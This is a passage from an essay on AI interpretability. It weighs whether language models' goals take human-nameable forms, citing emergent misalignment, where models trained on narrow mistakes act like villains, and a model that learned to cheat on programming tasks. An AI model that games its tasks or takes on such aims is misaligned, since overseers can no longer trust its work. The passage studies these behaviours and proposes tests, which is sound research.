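The test would also need a case where the right answer is known. Researchers could create one by rewarding a model according to a rule that only another network computes, such as AlphaZero's preference for certain chess positions. They couldn't create it by writing documents about the goal, because no one can describe it. If the method failed to pick out the resulting features, finding no such features in an ordinary model would be weak evidence that it has none.

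### How each side reads the record

People who think models have human concepts can point to emergent misalignment. The training rewarded or demonstrated only narrow mistakes, and the resulting misalignment could have taken any form, yet model after model acted like a recognisable villain. In their view, a language model's aims come from the characters in its training text, so even its bad aims are likely to be ones we have names for. The experiments with ethical words fit this view, as do the emotion directions that a model uses for itself and for others.

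Critics reply that a system that understands people well could play a villain whatever its own concepts were like. They can add that researchers planted most of the other goals, or found them by looking for familiar words, and that brief fine-tuning probably strengthens something the model already has. They worry most about models that learn from success at long tasks.

The persona results are evidence for human concepts, because the researchers used the features' effects to narrow the list from 1,000 to ten, and most of the ten were recognisable. The results apply best to models still close to their pre-training. The model that learned to cheat on programming tasks is nearer to what critics have in mind, but it was first trained on documents about cheating. A fairer test would follow one model through a long period of reinforcement learning without such documents and repeat the blind descriptions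 at intervals. If critics are right, the features that most influence the model's choices should become harder to describe as training goes on, while equally common features with little influence should not.
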